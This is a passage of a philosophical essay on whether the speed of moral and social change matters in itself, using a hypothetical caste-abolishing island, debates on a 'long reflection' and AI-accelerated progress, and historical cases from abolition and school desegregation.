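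Hanson also thinks the wait would change people's values. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to see that world as ideal. If ending the period of reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever. One reader replied that most of human history was static compared with the last two centuries, so people may be well suited to such a world. If so, the wait would be easier to bear, but Hanson's fear that it would never end would also be more plausible.

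These objections apply most strongly to an attempt to stop every change that would be hard to reverse. A ban on launching spacecraft to other stars would not require anyone to control how people marry or which languages they speak, and Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But everything outside a limited pause would keep changing, often for reasons that have little to do with argument. After 300 years, people might decide whether to launch the spacecraft using values that had changed greatly without anyone having examined them.

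MacAskill came to treat the long reflection as an ideal to approximate. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he says it is unlikely to happen and describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions, perhaps including free speech, to stop anyone from locking in everything else. A society that permanently protects free speech settles one question of value without further reflection, but leaves people better able to reconsider the others.

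The rule for ending a pause matters too. Suppose the assembly agrees not to burn the registers for 30 years, and the agreement lapses unless a majority renews it. Hanson fears that a minority could extend the wait forever, and this rule prevents that. An impatient majority could still end the wait too soon, but a rule that made this harder would again let a minority prolong it.

### More than one place to stop

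The case for taking time to reflect assumes that reflection would lead people to similar values. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Carlsmith calls the claim that most people's values would converge if they reflected a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Carlsmith doubts this because people begin with a jumble of conflicting commitments, and how they resolve the conflicts may depend on small differences between one person and another. He compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They may have read the same books and agree about nearly every ordinary choice. But if each could arrange the universe as they liked, one would fill it with bliss and the other would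 prefer it empty. He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate. People who have only travelled through the city may not realise that they are on different lines.

People can learn from experience that they are wrong about facts. Someone who misjudges the depth of a river, for example, finds out when she steps in. On an anti-realist view, nothing similar would correct a person who has made her values consistent but still cares about the wrong things. Realists can be more hopeful, but they need to explain how more thinking brings people closer to moral facts, and doesn't just make their values more consistent.

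Carlsmith also mentions problems with the notion of reflection itself. Some anti-realists say that what is good for a person to value is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. Suppose a high-born girl studies the scriptures for ten years and then works in the fields for ten. She sees the work as a form of worship and comes to value piety above everything. If she had worked first, she would have read the scriptures as a record of what landowners wanted labourers to believe, and valued solidarity instead. She has the same information either way. To say which order was ideal, she needs a standard for judging methods of reflection, and she can't get it from her ideal self without already knowing which self is ideal. Another thousand years of reading might make her surer of whichever view she reached first.

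This weakens the case for a very long reflection, but it leaves much of the case for a shorter one. Many ways of reflecting may still rule out the same mistakes. The girl might reject caste whichever order she followed, because either way she would learn that low-born children suffer from it and that the stories about their impure blood are false. People could then give up caste with confidence while still disagreeing about piety and solidarity.

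Stocker, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, adds that some good things may exclude one another. Athens offered broad political participation and individual liberty, while Sparta demanded compulsory military service, and no city could be fully both. If reflection can at best produce a list of good societies, then however long people reflect, they will eventually have to choose among them or let different communities choose differently.

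### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people may soon have much less time to make such choices. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that if current trends continued until the total research effort of AI systems matched that of human researchers, AI research effort would then keep growing at least 25-fold each year. But they think a century of progress in a decade is likely even on more conservative assumptions.

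To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

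MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everything would speed up equally. If everything did, including people, history would follow the same course in less time. Mathematics and computer science can advance quickly through reasoning and simulation, but drug trials and human learning can't speed up as much, and parliaments would keep to their usual timetables. For the people involved, it would be like living through a century of ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help them think things through, but children would take as long as ever to grow up.

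MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people would struggle to make good decisions during fast progress, but not that fast progress would be worse than slow progress overall. Their worry is about ending up with bad values or institutions, so it doesn't show that anything is wrong with a fast route to good ones. They are also describing fast changes in technology rather than in values, though technology can force people to settle questions of value that they had hardly considered. If people create digital minds that may be conscious, they will have to decide what they owe those minds, and early laws could be hard to undo.

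Some of these decisions could wait until people have much better advice. If AI systems far more capable than humans can be trusted to share human aims, they could help answer questions that arise after they exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other problems will arrive sooner, and that some solutions will work only if people adopt them early. For example, countries have a reason to agree to share power while they don't know which of them will come out ahead, but that reason disappears once one of them has won. People can therefore leave their descendants to decide how to use the resources of space, but they may have to agree now that nobody will seize those resources in the meantime. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development, mainly to make it safer but also to give society more time for public deliberation.

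A decision can wait only if nobody else can make it first and waiting doesn't itself settle it. The islanders can take a century to decide whether to burn the registers of birth, as long as someone keeps them locked up. They can't postpone deciding what to teach children about rank in the same way, because the schools open tomorrow and the teachers have to seat the low-born children somewhere. If the assembly reflects for 30 years and leaves the seating as it is, a whole generation will grow up learning their rank from where they sit.

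## Whether pace could matter in itself

People need time to adjust, notice mistakes and reflect, and a fast change may leave too little. Suppose the fast island has enough time. Its priests learned new trades before the reform began, its people had argued about caste for decades, and each of them understands the change and can help to stop it. They drop old habits as quickly as old values, and they would notice any mistake within days and reverse it without harm. Suppose also that the five-year reform falls exactly in the middle of the slow island's 120 years. If a year with half of caste gone counts as half a year of caste, each island has 60 years' worth, so neither benefits from ending caste sooner. Is the fast island's history still worse?

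Some people will feel that something is wrong with the fast island, but nobody has seen a society turn its morality around in five years without ruining or bewildering anyone. Our feelings about speed come from changes that ruined and bewildered people, so a person can accept everything we have stipulated and still be picturing the ruined priest. We can check by asking her what is wrong with the fast island. If she says that people must have felt hurried, or can't really have meant it, she is objecting to an effect that we have removed.

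She also has to say how she measures pace. Calendar time is probably the wrong measure, since the fast island's history would hardly be better if its people had also slept for 115 years. Rounds of reflection are a more sensible measure, but the people on the fast island have had as many as they need. She may still think that a gradual history has a better shape, or that changing quickly shows too little respect for what is replaced.

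### The shape of a life

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. A beautiful object that nobody sees and consciousness by itself may each have little value, but a person's enjoyment of the object can be worth a great deal. If histories are organic unities, the two islands' histories could differ in value even though the values of their years add up to the same total.

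Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life depends on more than the sum of its good and bad moments. He imagines one life that starts in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that starts in bliss and slides into misery. Most people would think the rising life better, even if every moment in it matches an equally good moment in the other. If only the sum counted, someone reading a biography could credit its subject with fifteen good years at the end of a happy childhood, and no later disaster could cancel them, but we don't read biographies that way.

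A sceptic may say that people who prefer the rising life are secretly imagining that the joys of maturity are greater than those of childhood. Velleman doubts this, because people asked for their reasons would probably not mention such a difference, but say that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. The same test gives less support to the objection to the fast island, because the reasons that come to mind are hurry, confusion and the danger of mistakes.

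The preference for improvement doesn't favour either island, because both improve. It could favour the slow one only if the value of a history depended on how steeply it rises. Velleman's discussion of an example by the philosopher Michael Slote suggests that it doesn't. One politician comes to power after many years out of office, while another has equal success when young and then loses office for good. Slote thinks the first has the more fortunate life because what happens late counts for more. Velleman suspects that a politician who could have ten good years in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would not much care which. He would care if he learned that the later success would be the culmination of a long rise, or that the earlier one would be followed by a decline.

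Even an upward trend doesn't make a life better by itself. If the politician won the lottery and retired instead of winning office, he might be just as well off from then on, but his years of struggle would have been for nothing. Velleman concludes that we can't calculate the value of a life from the amounts of well-being in it and their order alone, because we also need to know how the events are related.

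This is awkward for a gradualist, because we can't tell from the pace of a change how its events are related. Low-born families might petition for forty years, teach their children at night, go to prison, and then win everything in a single session of the assembly. Their victory would be sudden, but they would have earned it. On another island, caste might dwindle over 120 years because it gets in the way of trade, without anyone trying to end it. That slow change would have more in common with the lottery. A gradual history may seem better because each stage grows out of the one before, but a fast one can develop the same way. Believers could apply an old teaching about the equal worth of souls to the temple, then to the schools, then to marriage, all within five years.

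John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter, whom Velleman criticises, offer the gradualist more support. They think the value of a life depends on the pattern of well-being over time, so the steepness of a rise could matter. But we would still need a reason to prefer a gradual rise. Velleman says that someone may reasonably prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to one of steady contentment, or the reverse, and he cites the economist Amartya Sen as favouring equality between the moments of a life.

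If we extend Sen's preference to histories, the slow island ranks above the fast one, which spends nearly all of the 120 years at one extreme or the other. An island that abolished half of caste on the first day and the other half on the last would rank even higher, because it would also have 60 years' worth of caste, but spread evenly over the whole period. Someone who prefers evenness should therefore favor two large steps, which is not what gradualists want.

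### Whether a society has a life

A society may not have a life of the kind Velleman discusses. He argues that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care which sequence of good and bad moments it has. He also thinks nothing can be good in itself for a creature incapable of caring about it. So single moments can be good or bad for a cow, but no sequence of them can be better for it than another.

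An island seems no better placed than the cow. Its people can write chronicles and celebrate anniversaries, and its assembly can keep records and make plans, but it is the people who remember and care. If the island is not itself a creature in addition to its people, its history can be good or bad only for them.

The shapes of the islanders' lives don't clearly favour slow change. A low-born woman on the slow island who starts campaigning at 20, in the first year, will see half of the change if she lives to 80. On the fast island she would also see half of it by 80, but only in her last two and a half years. She would see none of it if she died at 77, and all of it if she lived to 83. Velleman thinks a person's life story may continue after her death, so he would allow that later success can still complete hers. A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, rejects this approach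 and holds that narrative matters to how well a life goes only when it affects our experience. On that view, speed can't make the islanders' lives worse once we have removed its bad effects on their experience.

On Moore's idea, a history might be good without being good for anyone. A gradualist could therefore say that 120 years of steady growth is better in itself than 115 years of standing still and five of upheaval. This view is possible but hard to distinguish from an aesthetic preference, and many people prefer a dramatic turning point. Velleman's arguments don't support it either, because he distinguishes the story of a better life from a story that is better to tell.

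### Cohen's conservatism

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a different reason to worry about what a change replaces. In *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some existing things are valuable apart from their consequences.
2. Someone who would happily destroy such a thing to get a slightly better one treats it as a mere container of value.
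3. That is a mistake, because we should care about the thing and not just about the value in it.
4. So we have some reason to keep it, even if a somewhat better replacement is available.

One of his examples is a fine statue that we would have to destroy to produce a slightly better one. He adds that people value some things because of their own special relation to them, as a family may value its old table. He also says that we have to accept some things as given.

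A caste society may contain valuable things that depend on caste, such as a liturgy that only hereditary priests know how to sing, although caste itself is not valuable and the argument doesn't defend it. When the islanders open the priesthood to everyone and write simpler hymns, they may lose something that the new hymns would not replace, even if those hymns were better.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we should care about things and not only about their value, but denies that this is enough to support the conclusion. Suppose a woman treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses. She may have no special reason for regret, even though she never saw the first dress as a mere means to something else.

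Nebel also thinks that Cohen's principle covers too much. It implies that we have reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one could replace it. It can even give us reason to keep a bad replacement. If All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, had just become a Christian rock label, the principle would give us some reason to keep the label and none to restore the college.

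According to another version, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, we have reason to preserve a valuable thing if we value it, because valuing something partly consists in seeing reasons to protect it. Nebel objects that we would also have reason to save a great work of art that nobody appreciated. He proposes that we have reason to preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake, including people and perhaps artworks and friendships, when preserving them is good for them. The Nazi Party would also be better off if someone preserved it, but that gives nobody a reason to do so because it isn't worth caring about, and the same is presumably true of caste.

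None of these versions mentions pace. Islanders who forget their liturgy over four generations lose it as completely as those who drop it in a month, so if Cohen is right, he has given a reason against both changes, though perhaps not a strong one. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as non-absolute, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how far we should honour it when it conflicts with other truths. Also, the replacement for Cohen's statue is only somewhat better, whereas equality is much better than caste.

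### What speed might add to a loss

A gradualist could argue that losing valuable things quickly is worse than losing them slowly. Scheffler's version suggests one reason. Nebel points out that people need time to become attached to something new. The fast island drops the liturgy while hundreds of people still love it, and before anyone can love the new hymns. On the slow island, the people who love the liturgy die one by one and the young never learn to care about it, so nobody is attached to it when it disappears. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) bases the case for conservatism on the pain of severing such attachments. But that pain is an effect of change, and we have removed such effects from the comparison. Without it, the slow island's only advantage is that nobody is left to mind the loss, and the liturgy is still lost there too.

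More time might also let people preserve parts of the old order. For example, the priests could teach the liturgy to low-born singers before that order ends. If the fast island loses the liturgy because its priests have no time to teach it, the two islands have not reached the same outcome. The fast island loses nothing by changing quickly if its priests still manage to pass the liturgy on.

People may need time to mourn what they are losing, but they can do most of that afterwards. Only a farewell has to happen while the thing still exists, and it requires advance notice rather than slow change. The fast island can announce the last service a month ahead and fill the temple. On the slow island, where fewer priests know the liturgy each decade, the last service may pass without anyone realising it was the last.

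On Nebel's proposal, it can also be bad for a conversation or a performance to be cut short. Suppose the priests sing a cycle of twelve hymns, one each year, and the reform is due in the ninth year. That is a reason to wait three years but not to change gradually, since a reform that dropped one hymn every decade would spoil every cycle from then on.

Valuing the past doesn't favour slowness either. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's cases can be explained if historical significance makes a thing valuable for its own sake. Both a custom that took a century to form and the bench where the assembly sat on the night it abolished caste may have that kind of value.

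### The reversal test

People may also object to faster change because they are used to the present pace. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect such status quo bias. It describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service, and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

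The test applies to any quantity that could be larger or smaller. If someone thinks increasing it would make things worse, we ask whether decreasing it would make things better. If she says no, she should explain why the present amount is better than those on either side of it, since this is true of few amounts. Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence. Many people expect bad results from raising it, even by a safe method, but hardly any of them would want to lower it.

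Bostrom and Ord don't apply the test to the speed of value change, but we can. Anyone who thinks faster change would be worse should say whether slower change would be better and, if not, why the present pace is best. The present pace is itself unclear, since values in the same society can change at very different speeds.

A gradualist can pass the test by saying that slower is always better. Bostrom and Ord allow a similar answer from the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to parents choosing their children's genes and seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. But if slowness is good in itself, a change that takes 10,000 years should be better than one that takes 120, even when both histories contain the same amount of caste. Few people who are uneasy about the fast island will be as uneasy about the slow one when they compare it with an island that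 takes 10,000 years. Their unease seems to depend on human timescales, such as how long people take to learn or grow old, and these matter through the effects we have removed. The gradualist could reply that the value of slowness levels off after a century or so, but would then have to explain why.

Someone could instead defend a middle pace. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of a transition, or the risk of a very bad result, can justify leaving things as they are. But a society that changes too slowly may fail to notice its mistakes. These are good reasons to avoid both extremes, but they concern the effects of pace, and they don't show that our current pace is right.

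The test can't prove that pace has no final significance. Bostrom and Ord say that it gives a less definite answer about very large changes, and the fast island changes 24 times as fast as the slow one. They also mostly set aside the possibility that the value of a state of affairs depends on how it came about, which is close to what a believer in final significance claims. So someone who still thinks the fast island's history is worse is not contradicting herself. But she can't say what makes it worse, and others who consider the same case don't share her intuition, so it should count for very little against any reason to go faster.

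Bostrom and Ord also give a stronger version of the test. Suppose a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors give people a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than they were at the start. Nobody would put poison back in the water to prevent this, which suggests that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the poison.

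We can try the same thing with pace. Suppose floods halve the number of days the island's assembly can meet, so it debates each bill once instead of twice to keep reform going at the old pace. When the floods end, reform will go twice as fast unless the assembly brings back the second debate. Unlike poisoning the water, bringing it back isn't absurd, because a second debate may catch mistakes the first one missed. But if the islanders would catch every mistake anyway, and nobody needed more time to think or adjust, it is hard to see what the second debate would be for.

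## The cost of delay

The second debate also does harm, because low-born families go on working land they can't own and sitting at the back of the temple while the assembly talks. Immediatism is the view that people should end a known wrong at once. Its best-known texts come from the campaigns against slavery and segregation.

### Heyrick, Garrison and King

Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807, but 800,000 people were still slaves in its colonies in 1824, and most abolitionists wanted Parliament to free them gradually. The English Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick, in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824), attacked this plan and asked her readers to stop buying West Indian sugar. The American editor William Lloyd Garrison had once agreed with the gradualists, and in 1831 he publicly asked God, his country and the slaves to pardon him for it. Martin Luther King wrote his *Letter from Birmingham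 Jail* (1963) to clergymen who had called his protests against segregation "unwise and untimely". The three share an argument:

1. A wrong continues for as long as the transition away from it lasts.
2. The people who wait are mostly not the people who need time to adjust.
3. Gradual plans often stall.
4. So people should end a known wrong at once.

Garrison illustrates the first premise with a man whose house is on fire. Nobody would tell him to raise a moderate alarm, because the fire destroys more of the house every minute. This is a reason to act early, and speed matters only as a way of finishing early. An island that did nothing for 60 years and then abolished caste overnight would inflict as much caste in total as one that abolished it evenly over 120 years, so the immediatist objects equally to both.

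King (1963) says he has never joined a protest that people who had not suffered from segregation considered "well timed". Heyrick faced a harder argument, because the gradualists of her day said that the slaves themselves needed the time. They compared immediate freedom to taking a captive from years in a dark dungeon straight into the midday sun. She replied that nobody thinks a rescue from a shark's jaws has to be gradual. She also thought that slavery caused the failings that supposedly made slaves unfit for freedom, so keeping them enslaved could not cure those failings.

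The shark analogy doesn't fully answer the dungeon analogy, because a freed prisoner's eyes do need time to adjust to the light. But his rescuers can take him out at once and shade his eyes. Anyone who locked him up again, supposedly to protect his sight, would have another motive.

For the third premise, Heyrick argues that plans stall because strong feeling fades, people who tolerate a wrong for a month find they can tolerate it indefinitely, and its defenders use the time better than its opponents do. She thought that the prospect of gradual emancipation "would beget a gradual indifference to emancipation itself". She had a recent example in the government, which promised in 1823 to improve the treatment of slaves throughout the West Indies but a year later was imposing the reforms only on Trinidad. King likewise says that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". The historical record is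 mixed on whether gradual plans usually stall.

### Pennsylvania's seventy years

Pennsylvania passed the first American law for abolishing slavery on 1 March 1780, but it freed very few people at the time. Anyone already enslaved stayed a slave for life if the owner registered them by November. Children born to enslaved mothers after the law passed had to serve the mother's owner until they were 28, so the first of them did not become free until 1808.

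According to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, the state had 3,737 slaves in 1790, 1,706 in 1800, 795 in 1810, 64 in 1840 and none by 1850. If the number fell evenly between those dates, people in Pennsylvania spent a combined total of about 53,000 years in slavery after 1790. The total is higher if the counts leave out children who were serving their mothers' owners for 28 years. These children's labor in effect compensated the owners for emancipation. Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania* calls the term far too long because it took up so much of the children's working lives.

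The plan nearly failed in 1781, when conservatives in the assembly tried to repeal it and to re-enslave people whom the courts had freed because their owners had missed the registration deadline. Opponents of slavery defeated the attempt with difficulty, helped by petitions and protests from black Pennsylvanians. In 1788 the assembly closed some of the law's loopholes. After that, slavery declined much faster than the law required. Some owners freed their slaves, the Pennsylvania Abolition Society bought and freed others, and many people escaped.

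A gradualist may be right that this was the best law the assembly would pass in 1780, since even so mild a bill passed by only 34 votes to 21. But in Massachusetts, judges decided in the early 1780s that slavery was incompatible with the state's new constitution, and the 1790 census recorded no slaves there. Owners there also had to adjust, and they did so within a decade.

### Antigua and Jamaica

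British emancipation comes closer to a comparison of fast and slow change, because one law allowed both. On 1 August 1834 about 750,000 people in the West Indies formally became free, and Parliament had set aside £20 million for their owners, as UK Parliament's *The West Indian colonies and emancipation* describes. But most had to keep working for the same masters, now as "apprentices". In Jamaica the apprenticeship was to last four to six years, depending on a person's job. King's Collections' online exhibition *The apprenticeship system* says the government hoped to ease the transition, leave time to build the institutions of a free society, and keep the sugar estates supplied with labour. Each colony could choose a shorter term, and Antigua and Bermuda chose to have no apprenticeship at all.

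The American Anti-Slavery Society sent two investigators, Thome and Kimball, to study the results of emancipation. Their *Emancipation in the West Indies* (1838) reports that Antigua had about 37,000 people, of whom 30,000 were slaves until midnight on 31 July 1834. Several American ships left the harbour that day because their crews expected a massacre. In one chapel the congregation knelt in silence while the clock struck twelve, then wept, shouted and embraced. The following Monday, a planter heard that the workers on one of his estates had refused to go to the fields. He found them standing with their hoes, waiting to learn what he would pay, and they all went to work once they had agreed on wages. The governor had always put the island under martial law at Christmas, but he did not do so that year. One planter praised the change by comparing it to passing suddenly from a dark dungeon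 into the sun, an image gradualists used as a criticism.

Thome and Kimball wanted the experiment to succeed, and their witnesses were mostly planters, officials and clergymen. This testimony is still fairly good evidence about disorder, since many of the planters had opposed abolition and had good reason to remember a riot. It is much weaker evidence of how the freed people fared. The planters had chosen immediate emancipation largely for their own convenience. One of their leaders had calculated that free workers would cost him a third less than slaves, and apprenticeship would have brought magistrates onto their estates.

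Antigua's planters could also expect freed people to keep working for them. In AAIHS's *Making Freedom in Colonial Antigua*, the historian Natasha Lightfoot explains that the estates had taken nearly all the island's land, which left freed people few other ways to live. Within months, the legislature passed a Contract Act that required anyone living on an estate to work there. Lightfoot says this was an attempt to apprentice people after the fact. Wages were very low and fell further over the next decades. The publisher's summary of Lightfoot's *Troubling Freedom* (2015) describes the new forms of control as in many ways indistinguishable from slavery.

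In Jamaica, where about half the slaves under British rule lived, magistrates sent from Britain were supposed to protect the apprentices during the delay. But apprentices who refused to work came before local magistrates, who were mostly planters and often had them flogged or put on a treadmill. A commission of enquiry called the treadmill in one parish "an instrument of torture". Its report caused an outcry in Britain, and the apprenticeship ended early, on 1 August 1838. The National Archives notes that freed people celebrated in the streets that year, which they had not done in 1834.

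Apprenticeship therefore did not stall, but it is hard to find anyone it prepared for freedom. That may never have been its main purpose. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) describes it as part of the planters' compensation, along with money, for the loss of their property. Comparing Jamaica with Antigua can't settle how much better immediate freedom was, because only Jamaica had spare land. But Antigua's experience does refute the prediction that people released overnight would be violent or refuse to work.

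### All deliberate speed

School desegregation in the American South is a clear example of a gradual plan that stalled. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. A year later it told local authorities to admit black children "with all deliberate speed", but set no date. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg reports in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that about 0.1 per cent of black children in eleven southern states went to school with any white children in 1955–56, and only 1.2 per cent did in 1963–64. A black child who was six at the time of the ruling would usually have finished school without ever having white classmates.

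Southern officials could have used the decade after Brown v. Board of Education to retrain teachers and redraw school districts, but they mostly used it to avoid these changes. In 1956, 101 southern members of Congress signed a manifesto against the ruling. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools in 1959 and kept them closed for five years, while white children attended private schools supported partly by public money.

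Then Congress allowed the government to withhold money from segregated schools, and the Court began to demand plans that would work immediately. Rosenberg's figure for the share of black children in the South who attended school with white children rose from 32 per cent in 1968–69 to 86 per cent in 1970–71. The measure is crude because it counts a black child in a school with a single white pupil. Many white families also moved or paid for private schools. Even so, the South desegregated its schools far more in those two years than in the previous fourteen.

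These cases support a narrower version of the third premise. Pennsylvania's law fixed the age at which each child became free, and apprenticeship had a final date, so every year brought the end closer unless somebody changed the law. "All deliberate speed" let opponents of the change decide when to make it. A gradualist could accept this and insist on an enforced timetable. That would answer the worry about stalling, but the wrong would still continue until the date arrived.

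### Adding the wrong to the model

The earlier model of adjustment counted only the harm that people suffer because their habits lag behind their values. On that measure slower was always at least as good. To include the cost of delay, suppose that the old wrong does h units of harm a year at first, and that this falls evenly to zero over the T years of the change. On average it does h/2 a year, so waiting costs hT/2. Suppose also that the harm of adjusting in any year is k times the square of the gap. The total is then

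hT/2 + (kD²/a) × (x − 1 + e⁻ˣ)/x², where x = aT

As before, D is the size of the change and a is the fraction of the gap that people close each year.

Stretching an instant change over a very short time t adds ht/2 of harm from the old wrong and prevents about kD²t/6 of adjustment harm. Each further delay prevents less adjustment harm than the last, so if the first delay doesn't reduce total harm, a longer one won't either. An instant change is therefore best whenever h is at least kD²/3.

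Just after an overnight change, when the gap is largest, people suffer harm from adjusting at a yearly rate of kD². They should change overnight if the old wrong does harm at a third of that rate or more. With D = 100 and k = 0.001, the threshold is about 3.3 units a year. The table uses those values, with a = 0.1, for a milder wrong and a more serious one.

| Length of the change | Harm of adjusting | Total if h = 1 | Total if h = 4 |
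|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 years (fast island) | 43 | 45 | 53 |
| 28 years | 24 | 38 | 80 |
| 50 years | 16 | 41 | 116 |
| 120 years (slow island) | 8 | 68 | 248 |

The best length for the change is about 28 years for the milder wrong, but every year of delay makes things worse for the more serious one. In both columns, the slow island has a higher total than an instant change. It does better than the fast island only if h is below about 0.6.

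Helping people adjust doesn't change the threshold, which doesn't depend on a, but it shortens the best delay where some delay is worthwhile. If people adjusted twice as fast, the best delay for the milder wrong would fall from 28 years to 14. A society that can afford pensions and schools to help people adjust therefore has less excuse for going slowly.

### Who pays for the time

A sum of harms leaves out who suffers them. When h is 1, taking 28 years rather than none prevents 26 units of adjustment harm and adds 14 units of harm from caste, a net gain of 12 in the model. But if the high-born avoid the 26 and the low-born suffer the 14, the delay harms the victims of caste to make the change more comfortable for the people who wronged them.

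Heyrick refuses to weigh the planter's interest against the slave's. She thinks that giving the two an equal right to be consulted confuses all moral distinctions. She argues that a man who has stolen an inheritance must return it even if that ruins him, and that long possession doesn't improve his claim. She hopes free labour will turn out to be more profitable for planters, but says emancipation should not depend on it.

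This principle is less reckless than it sounds. She says the consequences *to the planters* shouldn't count against freedom, but she treats a danger to the slaves differently. When critics warn that a boycott would leave the slaves to starve, she argues that it wouldn't, because planters would rather hire free workers than leave their land barren. So she seems to accept that a famine among freed slaves would matter.

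We can build this into the model by counting only what happens to the low-born. They have to adjust too, like the man who could once hope only for a dry hut and a kind master and now doesn't know what to hope for. If they suffer a share s of all the adjustment harm, an instant change is best for them whenever h is at least s × kD²/3. Even for the milder wrong, this holds if they bear no more than 30 per cent of that harm. If they bear more, some delay might be good for them, but the assembly should ask them whether they want it, rather than impose it the way apprenticeship was imposed on the slaves of Jamaica.

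Delay also harms some victims more than others. Heyrick complains that gradual plans reserved all the benefits of freedom for people who had never been slaves, when those who had suffered longest should have been first. Pennsylvania's law did this by not promising freedom to the generation already enslaved. A total for the whole population would not show the difference between a woman who died a slave in 1805 and a grandson who was free at 28.

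Compensation is another way to spare the people who lose by a reform. West Indian planters had asked for £64 million. Heyrick answered that if anyone deserved compensation, it was first the slaves, for years of unpaid labour. Parliament gave the owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. That was unjust, but unlike apprenticeship, money from British taxpayers at least did not take further years from the people who were owed their freedom.

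### Does haste provoke a backlash?

A gradualist may reply that reformers who go too fast provoke a backlash and lose their gains. If so, rapid reform could leave victims waiting longer than gradual reform would.

Heyrick answered that gradual plans enraged West Indian planters just as much as immediate ones. Pennsylvania's history partly supports this, since opponents there tried to repeal a law that would not have freed a single child for 28 years. People who oppose a change may object to the outcome rather than the speed, and a slow reform gives them longer to organise. The South did react fiercely to *Brown*, although the Court had let it desegregate slowly. The legal historian Michael Klarman has argued that this reaction eventually helped the cause, because violence against protesters turned northern opinion in favour of strong civil rights laws. Even if he is right, the people who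 were beaten still suffered, and it doesn't follow that a faster order would have met less resistance.

Benjamin Bishin and colleagues (2016) offer more direct evidence in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, which tested whether gains in gay rights provoke a backlash. In online experiments, they compared the attitudes of people who had just read about such gains with those of people who had not. They also surveyed people before and after the Supreme Court's rulings on same-sex marriage in June 2013. They found no sign that opinion turned against gay people or their rights, even in groups already inclined to dislike them.

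Random assignment makes the experiments good evidence of how people react to news of a change. They are weaker evidence of how people react to living with one, or of what happens when politicians campaign against it for years. By 2013 Americans had also been arguing about same-sex marriage for two decades, so the people likely to be shocked by it may already have made up their minds.

In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), Eugene Ofosu and colleagues analysed about a million responses, collected over twelve years from visitors to a website that tests biases. The responses recorded how people said they felt about gay people and how quickly they linked gay people with good or bad words. Bias was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell faster afterwards. However, in the 15 states where same-sex marriage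 became legal only because of the Supreme Court's national ruling in 2015, bias rose after the ruling.

This evidence supports both sides. Legal change seems to have sped up the change in attitudes where the state had acted first, but there may have been a backlash where it came from outside the state. However, the visitors chose to take the test, and states did not legalise marriage at random, so something else could have changed attitudes in both groups. The 15 states were also already more hostile. And many of the states that moved earlier did so under court order, which makes it harder to say that people resent change only when it is imposed on them.

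Neither study compares a fast legal change with a slow one that reached the same law, so they can't show that gradual legalisation in the 15 states would have avoided the rise in bias, or that the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage among Republicans is related to how quickly the law changed. They do count against the confident prediction that quick legal change will turn the public against the people it protects. A reformer who asks victims to wait because of backlash needs evidence about that particular case, including some reason to think that opponents would mind less if the same change took longer.

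### Ending a practice and changing values

Gradualists and immediatists often disagree less than they seem to, because a society can end a practice at once while its values change slowly. King used to say that the law could not make a man love him, but could keep the man from lynching him. The island's assembly can let low-born families own land and sit at the front of the temple tomorrow, though their neighbours may take a generation to care about them.

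Antigua freed thirty thousand people from slavery before most of their owners accepted that it was wrong. Thome and Kimball say that prejudice was weakening there, but nearly three years after emancipation they hardly heard anyone outside the clergy suggest that slavery had been wrong. In their view, the planters still had to repent of it.

Several of the arguments for going slowly lose much of their force once we separate changing a person's values from ending a practice. A high-caste woman may need years to make equality a value of her own, and she may be entitled to reach it by reflection rather than pressure. That gives her no claim to keep a servant in the meantime, since she can go on thinking about caste while the servant works elsewhere. Ending the practice also leaves her needing a new way to run the house, but helping her find one is usually fairer than delay.

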